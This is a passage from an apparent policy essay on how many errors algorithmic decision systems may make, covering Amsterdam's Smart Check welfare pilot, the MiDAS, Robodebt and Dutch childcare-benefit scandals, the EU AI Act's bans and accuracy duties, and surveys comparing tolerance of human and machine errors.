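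The city gave a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, which left no direct comparison. The small sample may explain the city's caution about bias. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

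In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's work.

### When the people affected say no

The Participation Council asked the city not to run the Smart Check experiment at all. It got some variables removed, but the project continued for another 20 months, until the pilot went badly. Critics can reasonably conclude that an operator may use consultation to make a decision look legitimate without giving anybody the power to change it.

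The municipality had abolished the Participation Council that winter, before the city council endorsed the decision to stop in April 2024, saying that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no sign that the dispute over Smart Check was the reason. A new advisory council may have up to twelve seats, and an amendment to its rules requires that benefit recipients or their organisations hold at least six (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

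Seats for affected people would not on their own have changed the outcome in 2022. Supporters of the participatory view can propose making the limits binding, so that an operator may not switch on a system until it meets the limits affected people set. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. If he was right, a binding vote would have ended the project before the pilot and saved some of the money spent on it.

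But a veto over the software would have left the caseworkers in place, along with the bias the city had found in their decisions. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory. A body that represents claimants should therefore be able to set limits for both the caseworkers and the model. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

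It is also unclear whether the Participation Council would have named an acceptable error rate if the city had asked for one. Its members objected that the experiment threatened citizens' fundamental rights, and a better threshold would not have resolved that objection. If someone with that objection rejected all 16 scenarios in Kay and colleagues' survey, the developer would learn only that the accuracy was too low. De Zwart thought the city was solving the wrong problem and asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

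## The view that some decisions admit no acceptable error rate

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the welfare model itself, and some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have turned this kind of objection into a general view. They hold that certain decisions should not rest on a prediction or an automatic rule, however rarely it errs. They accept that a court that hears both sides will sometimes convict an innocent person, but they think a low error rate can't make up for the lack of a hearing.

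### What an average leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency builds a much better model, whose flags are right 98% of the time, and starts fining everyone it flags. A woman receives a fine and asks what she did. The agency replies that 98 of every 100 people the model flags committed fraud. This gives her nothing to deny or explain, because it doesn't identify anything she did. If a caseworker had told her that a shop reported paying her wages in March, she could have answered that the shop had confused her with someone else.

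In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in which a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. He more likely than not sneaked in, which meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case, yet most people think he should win. Many would still think so if only 20 people had paid, so the problem doesn't seem to be that the probability is too low.

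Predictions of future crimes are even harder to contest. Someone accused of past fraud can produce payslips, but nobody can produce evidence that they won't commit a crime next year. The person can correct mistakes in their data but can do little else to challenge the prediction. Even if the predictions were always right, acting on them would mean detaining people for things they had not yet done.

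Supporters also object that people usually discuss fairness and error limits before asking whether a system should exist. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that legitimacy comes before fairness, because legitimacy concerns whether a system should have power over people and fairness only how it should use that power. Anyone who discusses fairness first tacitly accepts the power. The same applies to error limits, since a claimants' group that negotiates the false positive rate down from 5% to 2% has in effect agreed that the system may run. This is a good reason to ask first whether the system should exist, but a weaker reason to refuse to discuss error limits at all, because a group can oppose a system and still say which limits it would want if the system were used anyway.

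### Against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed version of the argument. It defines predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person. COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, fits the definition. Software that applies hand-written eligibility rules does not, nor does a model used to choose which streets police patrol. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences. These included COMPAS, software for hiring and lending, and a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

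They identify seven recurring flaws. One is that a correct prediction may not indicate what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't help. Setting a high bail because of a predicted risk can itself make reoffending more likely. Another flaw is that developers often predict a stand-in for what they care about. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted the cost of their healthcare instead of their need for it, and people with poor access to care can be very ill but have low healthcare costs. A third is that the training data may come from a place unlike the one where the tool is used. In some places that use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts there have detained too many people.

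Social outcomes are also hard to predict with any method. COMPAS could draw on 137 facts about a defendant, but it did about as well as a simple formula that used two, and no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. When base rates differ between groups, errors fall unequally on them, as the COMPAS dispute showed. People also adapt to being scored. One proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients whom a formula expected to gain the most years of life. Patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because they would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age.

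The last flaw is that none of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate way to contest a decision. People can challenge a decision only if they receive an explanation, can see their data and can reach someone with the power to change the result. All this takes staff, and developers usually sell these systems as a way to save on staff.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate, and that developers and operators should have to answer 27 questions about the flaws before using one. At present, campaigners and journalists have to prove the harm of each system separately, usually after it is in use.

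They found all seven flaws in all eight systems, but in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. They chose the eight partly because enough documentation existed, and drew the flaws from past controversies, so the other 39 systems might look better. But moving the burden of proof requires only that the flaws are common and that the developer, unlike outsiders, has the data needed to find them.

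This argument also differs from the one about hearings. Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency claimed for them, which implies that a better system could. One proposal they criticise would have used predicted deaths to decide who gets a new hip or knee. It would have avoided 10,512 operations on patients who would soon have died, but postponed 38,533 on patients who would have lived, which is nearly four wrong predictions for every right one. A far more precise tool would escape this criticism, but a defendant could still object that nobody can answer a forecast.

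For scarce goods, they suggest published categories or a lottery among everyone who qualifies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American states gave vaccines first to groups such as health workers and older people. A model might have ranked individuals by risk more precisely, but people could understand the categories, work out when their turn would come and argue publicly about who deserved priority.

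### Systems that do not do their job

Weighing a system's errors against its benefits assumes that it has benefits. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that researchers and policymakers too often take this for granted. The paper examines 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or as data-driven failed and caused harm. Some developers attempted impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others built a feasible system badly, used it in conditions where it didn't work, or misled buyers about what it could do.

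In one of their cases, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to take their English exam for a British visa. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts later put the error rate anywhere between 1% and 30%, a range too wide to tell whether the system met any reasonable limit.

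Raji and colleagues chose their cases from reported failures, so their work can't show what share of AI systems fail. AI has improved greatly since 2022, and many of the engineering failures they describe would be easier to avoid now. Better models don't help as much where the necessary data don't exist. A more powerful model trained on police records, for example, still wouldn't learn about crimes that nobody reported.

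### Michigan: fraud findings without fraud

People often cite three scandals over public benefits as evidence that automated decisions are intolerable. Each involved wrong outputs, unlawful rules and poor routes of appeal, but a limit on error rates addresses only the wrong outputs.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the state's own review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed about 70% of them, including 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

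Some of this was ordinary error. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to deceive anyone. The system was fairly good at finding overpayments but very bad at finding fraud, which depends on intent. If 15% of the computer's fraud findings were right, its precision was about the same as the hypothetical benefits agency's at the low threshold. But the agency's flags lead a caseworker to read the file, whereas Michigan's led straight to a penalty.

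MiDAS also had a separate fault in how it calculated earnings: it spread a worker's wages evenly over each quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using such averages to establish that a claimant had worked. This averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

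Claimants also had little chance to answer, according to their account in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. They said the system sent them a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, but did not explain why it had flagged them. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and anyone who did not reply within ten days was found by default to have committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. Many people learned of it only after the 30-day deadline for an appeal.

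In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for breaches of the state constitution, and the State of Michigan (2022) then agreed to pay $20 million. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two of the agency's supervisors and against four other claimants, because the state had offered these claimants several protections before it took away any benefits. The court thus decided the case on the procedure rather than the accuracy of the software.

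### Australia: a rule with no legal basis

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used the same kind of averaging over a whole year. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits in the second. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though she had reported everything correctly.

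The Robodebt software did the arithmetic it was meant to do, but the government had no legal authority to treat the result as a debt. A test showing that the averages were right for 95% of people would not have made the debts lawful. The government eventually admitted in court that it lacked this authority, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 400,000 people, and it promised to refund about A$751 million.

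The scheme also left people to disprove debts that the government had not established. Deanna Amato learned of hers, just over A$3,200, when the government took her tax refund. After she went to court, officials obtained her pay records and reduced the debt to A$1.48, as Progress in Political Economy recounts. *The ghost of Robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) cites the official inquiry's observation that most recipients could not disprove a debt because their old records were unavailable.

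That inquiry, a Royal Commission, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine, but not a ban on automated decisions. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

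### The Netherlands: nationality as a risk factor

Of the three, only the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal involved a model that learned from past cases. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the tax authority used the model to select applications for checking, based on a few dozen indicators that included whether the applicant had a second nationality. A limit on false positives could have covered parents who were selected even though their applications were correct.

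The Dutch tax offices' use of nationality was unlawful whether or not it improved accuracy. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found it "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, it found that the tax offices did not need the data to assess applications or to score risk.

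Parents were ruined by what officials did after the selection, not by the selection itself. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake or a missing document. Until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach, so many parents appealed without success. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found those in power "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". A perfectly accurate model would have spared parents who had made no mistakes, but those who owed €50 would still have had to repay thousands.

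In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### What the EU forbids outright

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies this view to a short list of practices, which it bans regardless of error rate. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. The banned practices include harmful manipulation, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, inferring workers' or students' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

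That last ban comes closest to the argument about hearings, but it is narrow. A tool may still support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places also has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act doesn't ban searching a database after the event, as UK police do, and it doesn't apply in the UK. Most tools for public benefits, hiring and policing remain legal if they meet the Act's other duties.

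According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the EU added two bans in July 2026 that took effect on 2 December. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, such as "nudifier" apps. Error rates are irrelevant to an app built for this purpose, because it causes harm when it works as intended.

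General image generators are a harder case, since they have many legitimate uses and may produce such images when a user gets around their safeguards. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban can also apply to providers who have not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Even under an outright ban, then, somebody will have to decide how often safeguards may fail and still count as adequate.

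### Officials make mistakes too

Defenders of these systems point out that people would otherwise make the same decisions, often badly and without leaving a usable record. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of simple statistical formulas with trained clinicians and found that the formulas predicted at least as well in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. Michigan reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled, which is lower than 85% but still very high. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was testing a model.

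This is a strong reply to the idea that removing the software solves the problem. But it doesn't answer the demand for reasons, because that demand applies to officials too. An agency wrongs a claimant in the same way whether it stops a payment because of a caseworker's hunch or a software score. An official can at least listen to an explanation that nobody anticipated, if the agency gives her the time and authority. Software can also repeat an unlawful rule on a scale that few offices could manage by hand, as happened in Michigan and Australia.

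### Victims of the missed cases

Banning a system also harms people if the system would have protected them. Suppose a tool helps social workers notice children in danger, and a city abandons it because it wrongly flags some families. The children it would have found stay in danger, and they get no hearing either. Supporters of a ban may answer that the state has a stronger duty not to wrong people itself than to prevent others from doing so. That seems plausible for punishment but much less convincing for child protection, where the state has taken on a duty to the child.

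The size of this harm depends on how much the tool adds. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Pennsylvania, compared its accuracy to a mammogram's, but their later study found that the original estimates were too optimistic. An operator who defends a tool by citing missed victims should have to show that it finds more of them than staff would with the same budget. The response to a flag also matters, because a visit that offers help does less harm to a wrongly flagged family than one that begins a case for removing the child.

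### When an appeal makes errors tolerable

The most promising reply is to accept that people are owed reasons and a hearing, and to make both part of the decision process. An error that someone can correct before it does harm is easier to tolerate than one that leaves a family without a home. EU data protection law takes this approach. Where it allows software alone to make significant decisions, the people affected usually have the right to ask for a person to intervene, to give their side and to contest the result.

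But a right to appeal often catches few errors, because it depends on people using it. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the fraud findings from the period. The state later reversed most of the findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software. Raji and colleagues describe how an algorithm in Idaho cut disabled people's assistance, and how the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results.

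The agency therefore has to hold a hearing before the harm occurs, without waiting for a complaint. This need not destroy the savings, although Wang and colleagues suggest it would. At its low threshold, the hypothetical benefits agency flags 5,850 of 100,000 claims. If a caseworker spent two hours on each, reading the file and asking the claimant about anything suspicious, the work would take about seven full-time staff. Spending even half an hour reading each of the 100,000 files would take about 30.

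### Which decisions the argument covers

Wang and colleagues say that a system needs more justification when the state runs it, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A fifth condition should be that the person can't contest the system's claim. A hearing can test a fraud penalty, because the penalty concerns something the claimant is supposed to have done. Detention based on a forecast is the hardest to defend, because it meets the first four conditions and leaves the defendant with almost nothing to rebut.

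The argument has much less force against software that reads mammograms. A patient wants to know whether she has a tumour, and nobody is accusing her of anything. Reasons may help her doctor check the result, but she would sensibly prefer a more accurate test to one with better explanations. The argument is also weak against a flag that only leads someone to read a file, provided the reading is a real check.

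For police face searches, this view supports limiting what officers may do with a match more than it supports banning searches. A match is a claim about the past, so a suspect can dispute it with evidence, as Alvi Choudhury tried to do. Police could adopt a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone. Before an arrest, the rule would require an officer to record independent evidence and check any alibi already available. The permitted number of breaches would be zero, and an auditor could count breaches from the case files without knowing which arrested people were guilty.

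## Do people tolerate fewer errors from machines than from people?

Supporters of the comparative view would accept a system that errs no more often than the people it replaces, but much of the public may want it to err less often than they do. Anyone writing a requirement then has to decide whether this preference justifies a stricter limit or is a prejudice that keeps useful systems from being adopted.

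Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, put the question to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. Their postal questionnaire described three tasks: assessing patients with chest pain, assessing patients with sore throats and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. It gave the current human performance on each, then asked how many cases an AI could miss or refer unnecessarily. These are the results for chest pain:

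| | Nurse now | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, of 100 patients who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups wanted the AI to make fewer errors of both kinds than the nurse, and the results for the other two tasks were similar. No test could prove that an AI meets the public's limit, since even 300 emergencies without a miss would show only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that an AI can easily avoid missing any serious disease by declaring everyone sick. These respondents wouldn't have accepted such an AI, because they also wanted fewer needless referrals.

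Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the figures come from roughly 225 and 155 people, who may have had stronger views than those who didn't reply. More importantly, the researchers didn't ask how many emergencies a nurse may miss. Someone who wants an AI to catch every heart attack may want the same of nurses. The survey is good evidence that people want better care than they now get, but it can't show that they tolerate fewer errors from AI than from nurses.

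### Asking about people and machines separately

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked about errors by both computer programs and human experts. Interviewers questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Everyone first answered questions about the country's main credit-scoring agency. Half were then asked about programs that judge job applicants, offenders' risk of reoffending and whether insured people live healthily, and the other half about human experts doing the same work. For each kind of error, respondents estimated how many of 100 people the program or expert would get wrong, then gave the highest number they would accept.

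Respondents typically expected algorithms to get 20 to 30 in 100 wrong but would accept only 5 to 7. Their answers about human experts were not consistently different. In hiring, people accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts. Answers also varied by age. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

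The wording may have made the gap look smaller than it is. Everyone answered first about a credit-scoring algorithm, which may have influenced what the second group said about experts. Respondents also always estimated how many errors would occur before saying how many they would accept, and people who expected more errors tended to accept more. They had only eight minutes to answer all the questions.

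People may also not have realised what their limits implied. On average, they would let a credit system wrongly flag about 6% of reliable borrowers. About 2% of borrowers actually default in a year, so that limit means nearly three wrong flags for every right one.

A much smaller study, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), polled staff, including secretaries, at a morning meeting of a radiology department in Copenhagen. The 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. The department had started using software to sort patients with possible knee osteoarthritis. It misclassified the first patient, and the team ran the poll after being surprised at how sceptical this made them.

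In earlier research, human readers had disagreed with experts on 10 to 14% of such images, and this software had been wrong on 13%. The staff were therefore asking the AI to make about half as many errors as trained people do. But they answered about AI right after answering about humans, which invites a comparison, and they may have heard about the first patient. The researchers also excluded one person who would have tolerated an error rate of 80% from AI and 30% from humans. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

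Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, provide the best evidence that people hold machines to a higher standard. In three studies of 4,566 Americans in total, they asked some participants how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked others the same about a human ride-hailing driver. In the third study, participants wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, on average, and the human driver to be safer than 68%. Each participant was asked about only one of the two, so the gap can't come from a wish to give different answers to similar questions.

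Not everyone was stricter with the machine. In the second study, 19 of 449 people would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, while only one of 447 would accept a human driver that bad. One question in that study was confusing, because it explained "50% safer" as a lower risk of death but asked people to answer with a rank among drivers. The rides were also imaginary, and very few people had been in a driverless car by May 2018, when the third study took place.

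### How much depends on the question

Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, ranked ways of deciding on their treatment in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*. Their rankings depended mainly on the error rate and on whether there was a second check. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little, and which of them did the checking hardly mattered at all. Yet some patients wrote that AI shouldn't be used at all. An objection to machines may count for less when people weigh several features together, as they would in a real choice, than when they are asked about it directly.

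Pooled results also suggest that any general resistance to AI is modest. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses without AI. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response without AI is more favourable than about 58% of responses to AI, where 50% would mean no difference. They argue that the resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan reports that another analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task, such as forecasting a product's sales, doesn't need a personal touch. However, both analyses cover general attitudes to AI rather than how many errors people will accept.

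*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) surveyed members of an online panel in four English-speaking countries about how important it is that AI tools be accurate, but didn't compare machines with people. Of the 300 participants, 170 answered the questions about both work and private life. Among those 170, about 24% called accuracy extremely important at work, compared with 9% in private life. The result supports setting error limits separately for each use, but it can't be used to choose those limits because the survey didn't define accuracy or ask for an acceptable error rate.

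In the other survey, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) contrasts this with experts' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from AI by 2100. This compares whole technologies, so it is little help in deciding how often a tumour detector may be wrong. About 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, but they might be much less willing to wait for a better screening test.

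### Why people might ask more of a machine

One explanation is that people think they drive better than average. In Shariff and colleagues' first study, the median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves more highly also wanted safer cars. This helps explain why few people want a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, but it doesn't explain why they would ask less of a human driver. When the researchers told participants that people tend to overrate themselves, the participants' average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars didn't change significantly.

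People may also forgive machines less. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises experiments in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans after errors, even minor ones, and more readily excused humans for the same mistakes. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Most expected healthcare technology not to make mistakes, and asked why anyone would introduce it if it did.

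People don't always react this way. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five grading problems with human tutors and five with AI tutors. They excused some mistakes by both, saying that people make mistakes or that AI forgets things. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review, cites studies in which people liked a robot more after it made a mistake and then behaved well.

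It can be reasonable to forgive a person sooner than a machine, because a machine's mistake can be better evidence of how it will err in future. A radiologist who learns of a mistake may avoid repeating it, whereas regulators usually approve medical software in a fixed form. Lenskjold and colleagues note that such software gives the same result for the same image on day 100 as on day one.

People also have good reason to fear errors at scale. Two of the Swedish women worried that an AI would repeat its mistakes systematically, while a single radiologist could miss only a few cancers in a day. Suppose 1,000 radiologists each miss 20 cancers a year. An AI doing all their work at the same error rate would also miss 20,000. Doubling one radiologist's error rate would add 20 missed cancers in a year, but a faulty update that doubled the AI's rate would add 20,000 unless somebody noticed sooner.

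Some people want someone to blame, or at least someone who must answer for the decision. A nursing professional interviewed for *Perspectives on AI-Driven Nursing Science Among Nursing Professionals from China* said that "human errors can be attributed to individuals". In a representative Danish survey by Ploug et al. (2021), respondents cared most that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. Blame can also affect the person who takes the advice. In an experiment in *Would I regret being different?* (2025), relying on AI led to stronger regret than relying on human advice.

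Finally, people may not know how often humans err. This probably explains some limits that are stricter than anyone achieves, such as those of the Copenhagen staff. But the Swedish respondents knew the nurse missed 16 emergencies in 100 and still wanted the AI to miss at most five or none. The Germans expected human experts to be wrong about as often as algorithms, and accepted few errors from either. Publishing human error rates would make the comparison fairer, but people might still not accept an AI that errs as often as a human.

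### What people say and what they use

Many people already use AI that nobody has shown to meet the error limits they say they would accept. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which 17% of the American public consulted generative AI about health at least monthly, and 25% of British family doctors used such tools in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Use has grown faster than agreement on what performance is acceptable, and developers mostly set the targets.

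People who use chatbots may still mean what they say in surveys about tolerating few errors from machines. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may have no quick way to see a doctor and can ignore the answer, while a patient with chest pain whom software sends home has much less opportunity to catch the mistake. The University of Gothenburg reports that more than 70% of the physicians in its survey had experimented with chatbots, but few relied on them for clinical decisions, which is consistent with their strict limits on errors. People may also use a tool without knowing its error rate.

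Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that attitudes don't translate directly into behaviour and that survey results depend heavily on wording. Daily use is therefore evidence that people find a tool worthwhile for their current tasks, but weak evidence that they would accept its errors where the stakes are higher.

### Should the limit follow the attitude?

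Critics of a stricter standard for machines argue that it delays benefits. If 1,000 patients had chest pain and 100 of them had an emergency, the nurse would find 84 emergencies and needlessly refer 594 people, at the rates in the Swedish survey. An AI that found 90 and needlessly referred 450 would do better on each measure, yet it would fail both the physicians' and the public's limits. For every 1,000 such patients who kept seeing the nurse while developers improved the AI, six more emergencies would be missed and 144 more people would be referred needlessly.

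RAND estimated that waiting for self-driving cars to be nearly perfect would lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over 30 years, but that assumes people would use cars only 10% safer than the average driver. In Shariff and colleagues' first sample, just 11% said they would ride in such a car. The researchers add that early crashes could put people off for years. A regulator predicting how much good an early release would do therefore has to consider how safe the public wants the cars to be, even if the regulator thinks that standard is irrational.

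People who favour a stricter standard for machines can point to differences between human and machine errors. I think those differences are real, but a lower average error rate is a poor remedy for most of them. If the worry is a faulty update, the requirement should provide for staged releases and a quick way to switch the system off. If the worry is that nobody answers for mistakes, the requirement should name someone who does, because an AI that made half as many errors as a nurse could still leave a patient with nobody to complain to.

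A margin above parity does make sense when it is unclear how the system will perform in use, as with the eye-disease software that did well in the laboratory and worse in Thai hospitals. The size of the margin should depend on how uncertain the test results are, not on an opinion poll, which doesn't measure that risk. The margin could shrink as evidence from real use accumulates.

An average of public attitudes can also misrepresent the people at risk. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* reports experiments in which claimants were more averse than other people to faster AI decisions that wrongly rejected more claims. Non-claimants misjudged how strongly claimants felt. The difference can go the other way on the roads. In a study cited in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026), pedestrians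 and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. An operator that surveys the people at risk should also ask them how many errors they would accept from the current human service.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies can separate a dislike of machines from a reasonable response to how machines' errors differ from people's. An experiment could do so by keeping the task, error rates and consequences the same while randomly varying whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It would also vary whether the errors are independent or repeated, whether a named person is responsible, and whether the decision-maker corrects its mistakes. Participants would choose whether to use the service, experience an error, and choose again. If 60% stayed with a human after an error and 55% stayed with a machine, researchers would need about 1,500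 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The experiment should include people who actually face the decision, and a follow-up should test whether their choices hold in a real service. A screening programme could offer patients a choice between a human reader and an AI with the same measured error rates, then see what those who had a false alarm choose next time. If the gap in tolerance disappeared once the two sets of errors were equally independent and correctable, and someone was equally answerable for them, requirements should address those features. If the gap remained, people would be objecting to the machine itself, and operators could respect that by letting them choose a human rather than by imposing a stricter error limit on everyone.

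## Should the law state a number?

Legislators could set a maximum error rate for AI systems in law, as they set speed limits. Instead, they have mostly required "appropriate" accuracy, "reasonable" steps or "highly effective" checks, which someone else has to translate into a percentage.

### What the AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing, education and public benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Under *Article 9*, the provider must reduce risks until the residual risk (what remains after all safeguards) "is judged to be acceptable". That wording doesn't specify who makes the judgment or how acceptability is measured.

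Article 10 requires an "examination in view of possible biases" in the data used to train and test the system, and "appropriate measures" against any found. It sets no maximum gap between groups. It also governs data, and a system trained on carefully balanced data can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the provider declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

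In the Act, "accuracy" means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not the share of its decisions that are right. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Commission gave this definition to the bodies drafting standards. It partly answers the objection in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) that the draft Act relied on accuracy metrics, which are often misleading. But the definition also lets a provider declare whichever metric seems suitable and makes its product look good.

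Another clause of Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". (These thresholds are pass marks for a test, not the score above which a system flags a case.) The Act therefore requires a numerical limit for every high-risk system, set before the test, but doesn't specify its value. A provider who chooses a pass mark after seeing the results breaks the rule, but one who allows 5% of honest claimants to be wrongly flagged may still comply, even if a rival allows only 1%.

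The Act gives some guidance on the value. Recital 74 says that the level should reflect the system's purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so a product could fall short because its competitors had improved, even if it still did better than people. Article 9 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, this is stricter than the British duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because it doesn't mention cost. But it is hard to apply when reducing one kind of error increases another. A benefits agency can always reduce its wrong flags by flagging fewer claims, but it will then miss more of the claims it should flag.

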